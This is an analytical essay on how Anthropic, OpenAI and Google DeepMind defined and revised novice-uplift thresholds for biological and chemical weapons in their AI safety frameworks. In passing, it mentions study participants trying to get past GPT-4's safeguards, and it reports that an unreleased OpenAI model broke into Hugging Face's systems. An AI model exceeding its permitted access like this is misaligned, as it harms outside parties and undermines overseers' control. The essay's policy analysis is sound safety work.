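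Mouton and colleagues also added three less typical teams, all with chatbots. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third team knew chatbots very well but lacked experience in biology or operations, and its plan ranked first. RAND credited the team's biology score to diligent reading of scientific papers. It also gave the team's plan a shorter review, which probably raised the plan's score. These results suggest that patient reading could sometimes make up for missing knowledge in 2023, but a chatbot could not. They don't measure uplift to novices, because no inexperienced team worked without a chatbot.

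### OpenAI's test of experts and students

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study that separated participants by training. They were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to the internet alone and the other half access to the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked individually on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

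| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness with GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answered dangerous questions | Standard version with safeguards |
| Conversations that included a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |

The measured gain in accuracy was about three and a half times as large for experts, and the gain in completeness was twice as large. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that chatbots help the least skilled most. Experts may have gained more because they asked better questions, and OpenAI noticed that their questions were more detailed.

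There are good reasons to be cautious about comparing the students with the experts, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison. The two groups used different versions of the model, and students spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. That may matter more than the average gain, because experts with only the internet were already a concern.

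None of the gains was statistically significant. Because OpenAI ran many comparisons, it required stronger evidence from each to avoid mistaking luck for an effect. It acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a forum post, pointed out that the sample was too small to reveal small effects, and noted that the AI critic Gary Marcus thought OpenAI's statistics understated what GPT-4 had done. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that when the danger is a weapon, missing a real effect can do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

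The study also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, although time savings had been the main finding of the system card ten months earlier. Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, and the company concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. It thought the physical work might be a sizable obstacle, especially for students.

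Commentators warned against taking either study as proof that chatbots posed no risk. Marcus argued that a real group could work together for much longer than OpenAI's participants, who had at most five hours, and that a weak result for GPT-4 was not evidence about GPT-5. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) wrote that both teams may have overstated their conclusions, since they had tested only planning and information gathering. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which joined OpenAI for a further round of tests, observed that the earlier ones had covered only written tasks. Later work, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), studied beginners directly, but by then the main frameworks had already included novices in their thresholds.

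## How did Anthropic arrive at "basic STEM backgrounds"?

Anthropic introduced the phrase "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published almost thirteen months earlier, had a broader trigger that could cover help to any kind of attacker. In the new policy, Anthropic explained why it worried about people with little training, but not why it drew the line at an undergraduate degree. In February 2026, it dropped the exact phrase but kept a nearly identical one.

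### The first version named no novice

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, two months after Dario Amodei testified to the Senate. A model reached ASL-3 if it showed low-level autonomous abilities, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Under the policy, a model could increase that risk by spreading existing abilities to more people, making attacks cheaper, or making new kinds of attack possible.

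Only the spread of abilities mainly concerns novices. A model that made a project much cheaper for a team of trained biologists could also have reached ASL-3, even if it was useless to a beginner. Anthropic said it expected the risk to rise first among attackers without state backing, but such attackers can be highly trained, as Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was.

The wording was probably broad because Anthropic hadn't yet settled what it was looking for. It was still developing its biological tests with outside experts, and it acknowledged that people disagreed about which threats mattered. The autonomy part of the trigger was more definite, since a model would set it off by passing half of a set of tasks, but Anthropic published no such number for weapons.

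The general design of the policy owed a lot to ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. On 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy, ARC Evals proposed that all leading developers adopt a "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a developer would state which model abilities it could handle safely with its current protections. It would then test its models and stop deploying them or making them more powerful if they exceeded those limits before its protections had improved. It would also have to explain how outsiders could tell whether it was following the policy.

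Anthropic later credited METR with introducing this framework, so the two organisations had presumably discussed it before either published. The proposal left each developer to decide which abilities were too dangerous, so it explains why Anthropic's policy has thresholds but not why Anthropic chose novices.

### Two wordings in one document

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, contains the novice threshold twice. A table in the main text describes a model that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons. Appendix C, which gives the detailed definitions, describes significant help to people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons.

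The change from "technical" to "STEM" makes little difference, since the table uses a STEM degree as its example. The change from "and" to "or" could matter more. Read literally, the table requires help that takes someone all the way to using a weapon, so a model that helped greatly with only one stage would cross the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the table. The difference may well be an accident of drafting, but the appendix's broader wording should probably take priority because the policy calls the table a summary of the appendix.

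In the appendix, Anthropic also explains how to judge whether help is significant. It would compare full access to the model with its 2023 baseline, for attackers who started without specialised expertise but had funding and up to a year.

A software engineer with a physics degree, plenty of money and a free year, for example, could learn a great deal from the internet of 2023, and only what the model adds to that counts as uplift. The long period therefore helps her with or without the model. Her money and time also make her a more serious attacker than the word "novice" suggests, because she can buy what she needs and recover from mistakes.

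"Basic STEM backgrounds" covers a wide range of people. Graduates in microbiology and computer science both have undergraduate STEM degrees, but the microbiologist is much closer to being able to make a biological weapon. The assumption of no specialised expertise might exclude the microbiologist, but Anthropic doesn't say how much knowledge counts as specialised. A test using only biology students could therefore produce quite a different result from one using only programmers.

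### The reason Anthropic gave

Next to the threshold, Anthropic wrote that a model this capable "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do such harm, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The first statement is a short form of the actor-pool argument, that novices matter because there are so many of them. The second is also needed, because more potential attackers wouldn't necessarily mean more harm if defences improved just as quickly.

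This reasoning supports a threshold near the lowest skill level, but it doesn't identify a particular academic degree. The number of potential attackers would also rise if a model could help people who had only finished secondary school, or if it could help every doctoral biologist and nobody else. Anthropic needed another reason to choose a point between these two levels, and it admitted in a footnote, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It said it kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treated the list as sensitive, but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

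The confidential list may therefore have mattered more in practice than the published phrase. Outsiders can read that the help must be "significant" and that the person has a basic background, but they can't check which abilities Anthropic would count, so the threshold is hard for them to apply. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the list confidential, since a detailed public list of the most worrying abilities could be useful to an attacker.

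Anthropic said it had chosen which capabilities to prioritise after commissioning research, reading public studies, and talking to experts, forecasters and other companies. It didn't say which of these had led it to focus on novices. Anterola and colleagues complain that AI companies have generally produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and Anthropic's novice threshold largely fits that description.

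The record of changes at the end of version 2.0 doesn't explain the choice much either. It lists eleven notable changes, including a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and the demotion of autonomous replication from a trigger to a "checkpoint", but doesn't mention that the weapons trigger now specified a person with basic training. The new wording was narrower, because cheaper or faster work for trained attackers no longer clearly counted, though Anthropic may have thought it was only spelling out what it had always meant by catastrophic misuse.

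### From fixed tests to a case for safety

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company had previously planned to specify its tests in advance, but now required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger the safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

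To make this case, staff had to identify the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and show that they hadn't left out any route that carried a substantial part of the risk. They had to do the full assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That could mean four times the effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model also required a new assessment.

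Critics objected that the company would now judge its own models by tests it could choose as it went along, when it had a strong commercial interest in releasing those models. Defenders replied that the 2023 policy, version 1.0, hadn't fully specified its tests either. Both points are fair, and the defenders' point is especially strong for weapons because version 1.0 had no published pass mark for them.

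Anthropic had also found one of its earlier requirements too ambitious. Version 1.0 required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the danger. In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain hadn't been explicitly designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't make such predictions confidently. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and judged the added risk minimal.

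### A second threshold for expert teams

Until March 2025, Anthropic's policy had only one weapons threshold. The policy required a follow-up assessment of any model that needed ASL-3, to confirm that it didn't need the stronger ASL-4, but it didn't define what would require ASL-4 for weapons.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 31 March, named the existing threshold CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially improve the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. The model might do this by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections, but had not yet described them.

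The detailed definition of CBRN-4 differed slightly from its label, describing a team with the skills of newly qualified doctoral biologists whom the model would raise to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. A wealthy private group could in principle assemble the starting team, so the definition was mainly about how far the model raised people's abilities. It also left a wide gap between the two thresholds. A model that could give a doctoral biologist moderate help with a known weapon, but give a beginner little help, would not clearly reach either one.

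Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into neat levels. That view is sensible, and it means that the gap between a graduate and a state-backed team reflects a choice about where to draw lines.

### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

The ASL-3 standard has a deployment half, which guards against misuse, and a security half, which guards against theft. In plans it published alongside version 2.0, Anthropic described four layers of protection for deployment:

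- controls on who gets which kind of access
- automatic filters that check questions and answers as they are written
- slower monitoring that looks for dangerous patterns afterwards
- procedures for finding and quickly fixing new jailbreaks

The plans for security included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and planting fake weights to reveal intruders.

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that worked on every kind of question was more likely to cause this than a theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model,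 so Anthropic thought they made little difference to the risk.

This is the clearest sign that the actor-pool argument shaped which safeguards Anthropic thought necessary, as well as the wording of the threshold. A weakness of the argument is that a single thief could publish the weights, and then anyone could use them without safeguards. Anthropic presumably judged this unlikely, since its reasoning works only if most thefts don't lead to publication.

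Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers a range of biological tests, including trials of how much the model helped people, probing by experts, and written and visual questions about virology. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out the kind of uplift that ASL-3 was meant for. Because the burden of proof lay with the company, its decision to apply ASL-3 is not evidence that a graduate with Opus 4 could have made a weapon. Experts also tested the model against the higher threshold, which had existed for less than two months. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

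The precaution soon became normal. In early 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 as well.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The new threshold kept most of CBRN-3's description of the person, but much of the rest changed.

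| | Version 2 (from October 2024) | Version 3 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | The same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Scale of harm | None specified | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Attacker's time and money | Up to a year, with funding | None specified |
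| Comparison without the model | Online resources of 2023 | None specified |
| What Anthropic does | Must apply ASL-3 | Plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |

The new threshold leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, for which getting the material is usually a bigger obstacle than knowing how to use it. It also leaves out chemical and biological weapons that couldn't do much damage. Under the 2024 wording, a model that helped a graduate make a crude weapon capable of harming a few people could have met the threshold, because the policy set no minimum level of harm.

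It is less clear how much damage is now enough. According to a footnote, "catastrophic risk" generally means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed several hundred people might not meet that description. But version 3.0 reserved its upper threshold for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which suggests that Anthropic had something smaller in mind for the lower one. The word "potential" leaves Anthropic even more room for interpretation.

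The removal of the comparison may matter more than that of the weapons. Version 2 specified what the attacker had and compared the model with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic may still use the same assumptions when it tests models, but the policy no longer states them. Only the upper threshold still mentions 2023. In a later revision, its baseline is what a team could do with that year's best AI models, which isn't quite the same as that year's online resources.

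### What a developer now has to argue

In version 2, Anthropic had to show that a model was too weak to cross the threshold. Version 3 instead recommends that a developer whose model has crossed the threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model.

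An argument of this kind can take safeguards into account. Even if a model could in principle be very helpful to a novice, the developer could argue that the risk was low because the model's filters were hard to get past. This is closer to what people ultimately care about, but it is harder to check, since an outsider has to assess the filters, the likely attackers and the model.

Anthropic had wanted to avoid deciding on its safeguards too far ahead, and wrote that lists of required controls for future models were "overly rigid". It admitted that a drawback of its new approach was that developers could have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. It preferred that independent bodies judge the arguments, ideally with governments involved.

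For now, Anthropic makes most of these judgements itself. It has promised a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains. It guarantees an outside review of the report only if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Crossing a weapons threshold alone doesn't guarantee a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, can ask for one.

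For known weapons, Anthropic says developers across the industry will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to how it once described ASL-2 security. The change fits its earlier view that jailbreaks matter more than theft when the concern is many novices. But Anthropic still plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

### The wording in force

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The lower weapons threshold in version 3.4 is word for word the same as in version 3.0.

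Anthropic did change the upper threshold, in version 3.3 in May. The earlier threshold covered significant help to attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version covers replacing a world-leading specialist, and it lowers the scale of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the upper threshold among the policy revisions but none to the lower one.

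Anthropic has had less need to revise the lower threshold because it now routinely assumes that its strongest models have crossed it. It treated both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the capabilities at this threshold, which it calls CB-1, and gave them the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

Outside reviewers now focus on the upper threshold too. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats that model and several others as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds. The remaining dispute is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests for this with outside groups and to run larger trials with people. As far as they knew, the company had not introduced a new automated test for the upper threshold since May 2026.

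## How did OpenAI come to make novice uplift its lowest level?

In December 2023, ten months before Anthropic did so, OpenAI defined a weapons threshold in terms of help for people with basic training. Its first framework also had two lower levels, one of them for help to experts, but OpenAI could release a model at either level without special safeguards. In April 2025 it removed both, which left help for novices as the lowest level.

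### Four levels in 2023

In the Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas, including CBRN. The CBRN levels were:

- Low covered models about as useful as textbooks and search engines.
- Medium covered models that gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.
- High covered models that gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. It also covered models that enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.
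- Critical covered models that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat, enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel one, or could do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human.

For a known weapon, the level was higher when the model helped people with less training. Helping experts was rated Medium, helping someone who had taken one biology course was High, and helping someone who had taken none was Critical. A model that helped only experts could reach the upper levels only if it helped them make something new or did the work by itself.

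OpenAI called these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. It also drew up a sample scorecard, with placeholders instead of results, to show how it might test a model. The sample model was rated Low because neither biologists with doctorates nor undergraduates with some biology did better on a written task with GPT and a search engine than with a search engine alone. Six weeks later, OpenAI published an experiment with almost the same design, in which the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. The result was weak, but it fits the order of the levels because it suggests that a model would reach Medium before High.

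### Why helping experts ranked lower

OpenAI gave a short reason for each level. At Medium, it accepted that a model might teach experts critical information faster than existing resources could, but it thought the "risk is limited as experts already have significant domain expertise and reputation".

The point about expertise, that people who can nearly do something already gain little from help, holds for a specialist working on a familiar problem. It holds less well for one working outside their own branch, as Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was. OpenAI also gave tacit knowledge as an example of what a Medium model might supply. Sceptics such as Kathleen Vogel thought that even specialists struggled to acquire it, so a model that supplied it could help them a great deal.

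OpenAI didn't explain the point about reputation, but it presumably meant that experts have careers to lose, so few would try to make a weapon. That is surely true of most experts, but the danger comes from exceptions such as the US weapons scientist whom Mukunda and colleagues held responsible for the anthrax letters. If one in ten thousand of the 30,000 people in Kevin Esvelt's estimate were willing to cause mass death, there would be three of them.

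OpenAI used the actor-pool argument for its High level, writing that helping people who have basic training would be "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action". It thought this especially true of biological and chemical weapons, because their materials are easier to get than those for nuclear ones. OpenAI also put helping an expert develop a novel threat at this level, because even a weak new weapon would be a warning that much worse ones were coming, against which vaccines and other defences might not work.

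### Which levels blocked a release

OpenAI planned to score each model once without its safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below, and it could continue developing a model only if that score was High or below. If a model scored High without safeguards, OpenAI also had to protect it better against theft.

If a model could guide a biology student through making a known weapon, OpenAI would score it High and not release it. If the company then added refusals and filters, and tests showed that users could no longer get that much help, the score would fall to Medium and OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI noted that offering the model only to trusted users might also be enough.

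The entry trigger was already at High in 2023, and a model that only helped experts with known weapons didn't reach it. Medium was still the standard that safeguards had to meet, so OpenAI accepted that it might release products that gave experts meaningful help with known weapons.

Critics paid more attention to the top of the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the document had exceeded his expectations but that its Critical thresholds seemed too high. He wrote about the framework again when OpenAI revised it.

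### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, kept only High and Critical. A model is now High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", another term for uplift, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The same ability can rank quite differently in the two versions and in the later Frontier Governance Framework:

| What the model can do | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Governance framework (2026) |
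|---|---|---|---|
| No more than textbooks and search engines | Low | No level | Tier 1 |
| Help experts create a known threat | Medium | No level | Tier 1, at least if the help is minor |
| Help people with basic training create a known threat | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Enable people with no training to create a known threat | Critical | High, by implication | Tier 2, by implication |
| Enable an expert to develop a less dangerous novel threat | High | No level | Unclear |
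| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Do the whole job with no human | Critical | Critical, for biological threats | Tier 3, for biological threats |

OpenAI said that Low and Medium had played no part in its operations. Neither level required any safeguards, but OpenAI overlooked Medium's role as the standard for release. Version 2 replaced that standard with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether they do, and the company's top leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement. It allows OpenAI to consider more than a score can capture, such as who will have access and how quickly monitors would catch misuse, but it also depends more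 on the judgement of people inside the company.

Mowshowitz objected to losing Medium. He thought the two lower levels had helped people compare models' capabilities on a scale that ran from no danger to the point where training should stop. He granted that these levels might look useless, since everyone had agreed that Medium models were safe to release and any decent model would by then be at least Medium. But with Medium gone, a model could go from giving experts no help to giving them a great deal without any change in its official rating. OpenAI still publishes results for individual tests, so outsiders can follow some of this progress, but they have to interpret the results themselves.

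In the new version, helping an expert develop a novel threat also no longer counts as High. OpenAI had redefined High as a large increase in an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as an unprecedented kind of threat. A weak novel weapon doesn't fit well in either level. The new definitions are tidier, but OpenAI lost the early warning it had wanted in 2023.

Removing "anyone" from Critical had a larger practical effect. Under the Beta, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could guide a person with no scientific training to a known weapon, unless its safeguards brought the score down. Under version 2, such a model is only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it but has to protect it from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. This is odd if the main worry is the number of potential attackers, because far more people have no scientific training than have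 a little. OpenAI had written in 2023 that the ability to guide untrained people would "maximally extend accessibility". There is a practical case for the change, because safeguards that stop a biology student should also stop someone who knows less, and testers would struggle to tell the two thresholds apart.

Version 2 also changed the baseline. The Beta had compared models with "existing resources", which by 2025 could have included ChatGPT. The new baseline is fixed at 2021, so OpenAI can't excuse a new model by arguing that last year's was nearly as helpful.

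Some changes made the novice level narrower or vaguer. OpenAI dropped the example of an introductory biology course, so it is less clear how little training a novice can have. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. It also decided to concentrate on biological tests and use them as indicators for chemical weapons.

OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument is that one company's safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use another company's model, but the clause makes the safeguards required at the novice threshold depend partly on what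 competitors do.

### Treating models as High

When version 2 came out, OpenAI said its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer terminal and connect to a user's other applications, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking "a precautionary approach". It repeated this reasoning for GPT-5 the next month.

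These two announcements refer to a novice creating "severe biological harm", whereas the framework's definition refers to "known biological or chemical threats" and sets no minimum harm. OpenAI was probably summarising, since the whole framework is about severe harm, but the announcements' wording implies a higher threshold.

OpenAI explained the precautionary reasoning more fully in the Frontier Governance Framework. Some of OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't show that it has. A model that can't solve ordinary laboratory problems almost certainly can't coach a beginner through a long series of them. Even if a model solves them all, the beginner could still fail for reasons that a written test doesn't cover. OpenAI therefore applies its safeguards once the tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which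 could be well before the model could help a novice make a weapon.

In July 2026, a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* applied the same precaution to a whole family of models. It treats all three as High for biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. This supports Mowshowitz's objection, because the rating puts Luna in the same category as the company's flagship model and ChatGPT agent without showing how much they differ.

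By November 2026, OpenAI had stopped hedging about whether its new models reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as having "determined" that both models "meet" it. The new wording doesn't seem to reflect a sudden jump in ability, because Mowshowitz also found that results on the High-level biological tests had fallen slightly. He doubted that the models had reached Critical in biology, but wasn't confident of this.

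OpenAI now also gives different people different levels of access. It said it would reserve the most sensitive biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for "trusted defenders", and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists trust-based access among the safeguards. Such schemes depend on an idea close to the Beta's point about reputation, that people with known identities and professional standing are less likely to misuse a model. Checking who someone is makes this idea more convincing than it was as a claim about experts in general, though such checks wouldn't necessarily have excluded a scientist at a weapons laboratory.

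### Tiers for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Tier 2 of the new framework copies the novice threshold from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, including the 2021 baseline.

Tier 1 brings back much of what OpenAI had deleted a year earlier. Its two halves correspond roughly to the old Low and Medium levels. But Medium had covered *meaningful* help for experts, whereas Tier 1 covers a model that gives them "minor uplift" or "lowers barriers". A model that gave experts a great deal of help with a known weapon, but gave novices very little, would belong in Tier 1 if "lowers barriers" includes large reductions, and in no tier if it doesn't.

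In OpenAI's examples, a Tier 1 model gives general information that an expert has to interpret before anyone can act on it, although it may also give detailed step-by-step guidance. Using a Tier 2 model is more like talking to a specialist, and the model helps the user accurately diagnose what has gone wrong. The tiers differ mostly in whether the model or the user supplies the judgement. This describes novice uplift more usefully than the formal definition does, because testers can look for it in a model's answers.

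The legal framework also covers much smaller disasters. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's minimum is thousands of casualties. A novice's attack that killed a hundred people would therefore be large enough for OpenAI to consider under the legal framework but not the Preparedness Framework, even though the novice threshold has the same wording in both.

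### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. The basic idea of the novice level dates from then, but OpenAI wrote the current definition in April 2025.

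OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for its newer practices in training, which may be the same project. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate tests for High and Critical biological abilities, so the novice level remained in use.

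The delay matters more at Critical, the framework's highest level. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach Critical, for cyberattacks. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then, but had apparently not published the updated framework.

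In the August announcement, OpenAI described no change to its biological thresholds. It wanted to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, mainly because a model can now do damage during development. Applying safeguards earlier would make less difference to the novice threshold, because a novice outside the company can't use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it, and High already requires security against theft during development.

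## Why does Google DeepMind name low-resourced actors instead of novices?

Google DeepMind has given no public reason for naming low-resourced actors, either in its Frontier Safety Framework or in the posts announcing its revisions. It first named amateurs, in May 2024, and switched to a "low-resourced actor" in February 2025. Judging from the documents, I think the new term suited an argument about theft that first appeared in the same revision. People with few resources might gain a lot from a model but probably couldn't steal it.

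### Amateurs and experts in 2024

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 May 2024. It called its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), and each one described the least a model would have to be able to do to open a path to severe harm. Two of them concerned biology:

- "Bio amateur enablement" covered a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.
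- "Bio expert enablement" covered a model that could significantly help an expert develop novel ones, leading to "an incident of high severity".

An expert was someone with at least a doctorate. Google DeepMind didn't define a non-expert, so on a plain reading the term covered everyone else, from a school leaver to a laboratory technician with twenty years' experience.

Google DeepMind explained that it worried about amateurs because many biological threats were out of their reach for lack of knowledge, which a language model might supply. This reasoning is closer to Kevin Esvelt's view than to Kathleen Vogel's, since it leaves out hands-on skill. The company included an expert level because very few biological agents can do exceptional damage, and experts might find or create more.

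Google DeepMind's framework described several grades of protection but did not yet assign them to either level. The company promised to pause work or take other steps, such as more precise testing, if a model reached the warning marks in its tests before suitable protections were ready. The framework had no levels yet for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the company was already testing for them.

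### One level instead of two

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced both biology levels with a single one, "CBRN uplift 1". A model reached this level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses) and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Later versions haven't restored the expert level. In September 2025, version 3.0 widened the description to "low to medium resourced actors".

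The change altered who counts. Assuming the help is large enough and the possible harm severe enough, a plain reading gives:

| Who the model helps | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner with little money | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A wealthy group with no trained scientists | Covered | Not covered | Depends on what "medium" includes |
| A scientist with a doctorate but few resources, working on a known threat | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
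| The same scientist, working on a novel threat | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A well-funded team of experts, working on a novel threat | Covered | Not covered | Depends on what "medium" includes |

The third row shows the gain. Most of the 30,000 people in Esvelt's estimate presumably have modest means, so any of them acting alone would count. Under version 1.0, they counted only if they were making something new.

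The drawback is that the definition can now exclude attackers because they have money. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist might have benefited greatly from a patient adviser, but the cult was hardly low-resourced. With the word "medium", the definition may include such a group again.

It is also unclear what counts as a resource, and the glossary Google DeepMind added to the framework in April 2026 doesn't define the term. For example, the weapons scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters may or may not be low-resourced, depending on whether his employer's equipment counts as his. The company may be using "resources" loosely to include skill, in which case its threshold is closer to a novice threshold than the table shows.

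Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, lists three key changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent process for safeguards, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. It doesn't mention the new description of the attacker. Version 1.0 had a column of reasons for each threshold. In version 2.0 the equivalent column explains the recommended security level instead, so the company no longer published a reason for choosing this attacker.

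### The argument about theft

Version 2.0 was the first to recommend how well a developer should guard a model at each level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, argues that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so a leak of the model's weights could be very damaging. But it adds that the people likely to gain the most uplift have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of a theft at the level of "OC3" groups. This category comes from RAND's work on protecting model weights and includes cybercrime syndicates.

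Google DeepMind's claim that the people it worried about were unlikely to steal a model depends on defining them by their resources. Stealing a model from Google takes money, people and computer skills, and you can infer very little about whether someone has those from their ignorance of biology. A criminal gang could be very good at breaking into companies even if its members were complete beginners in a laboratory. The claim would have been harder to make if Google DeepMind had kept the word "non-expert".

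Another possible explanation is that Google DeepMind may simply have preferred to describe attackers in general by their resources rather than their skill, since version 2.0 made a similar change to its cyber thresholds. One 2024 threshold covered helping an "amateur" carry out severe attacks, and its nearest successor covered cutting the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Both explanations are guesses, and they could both be right.

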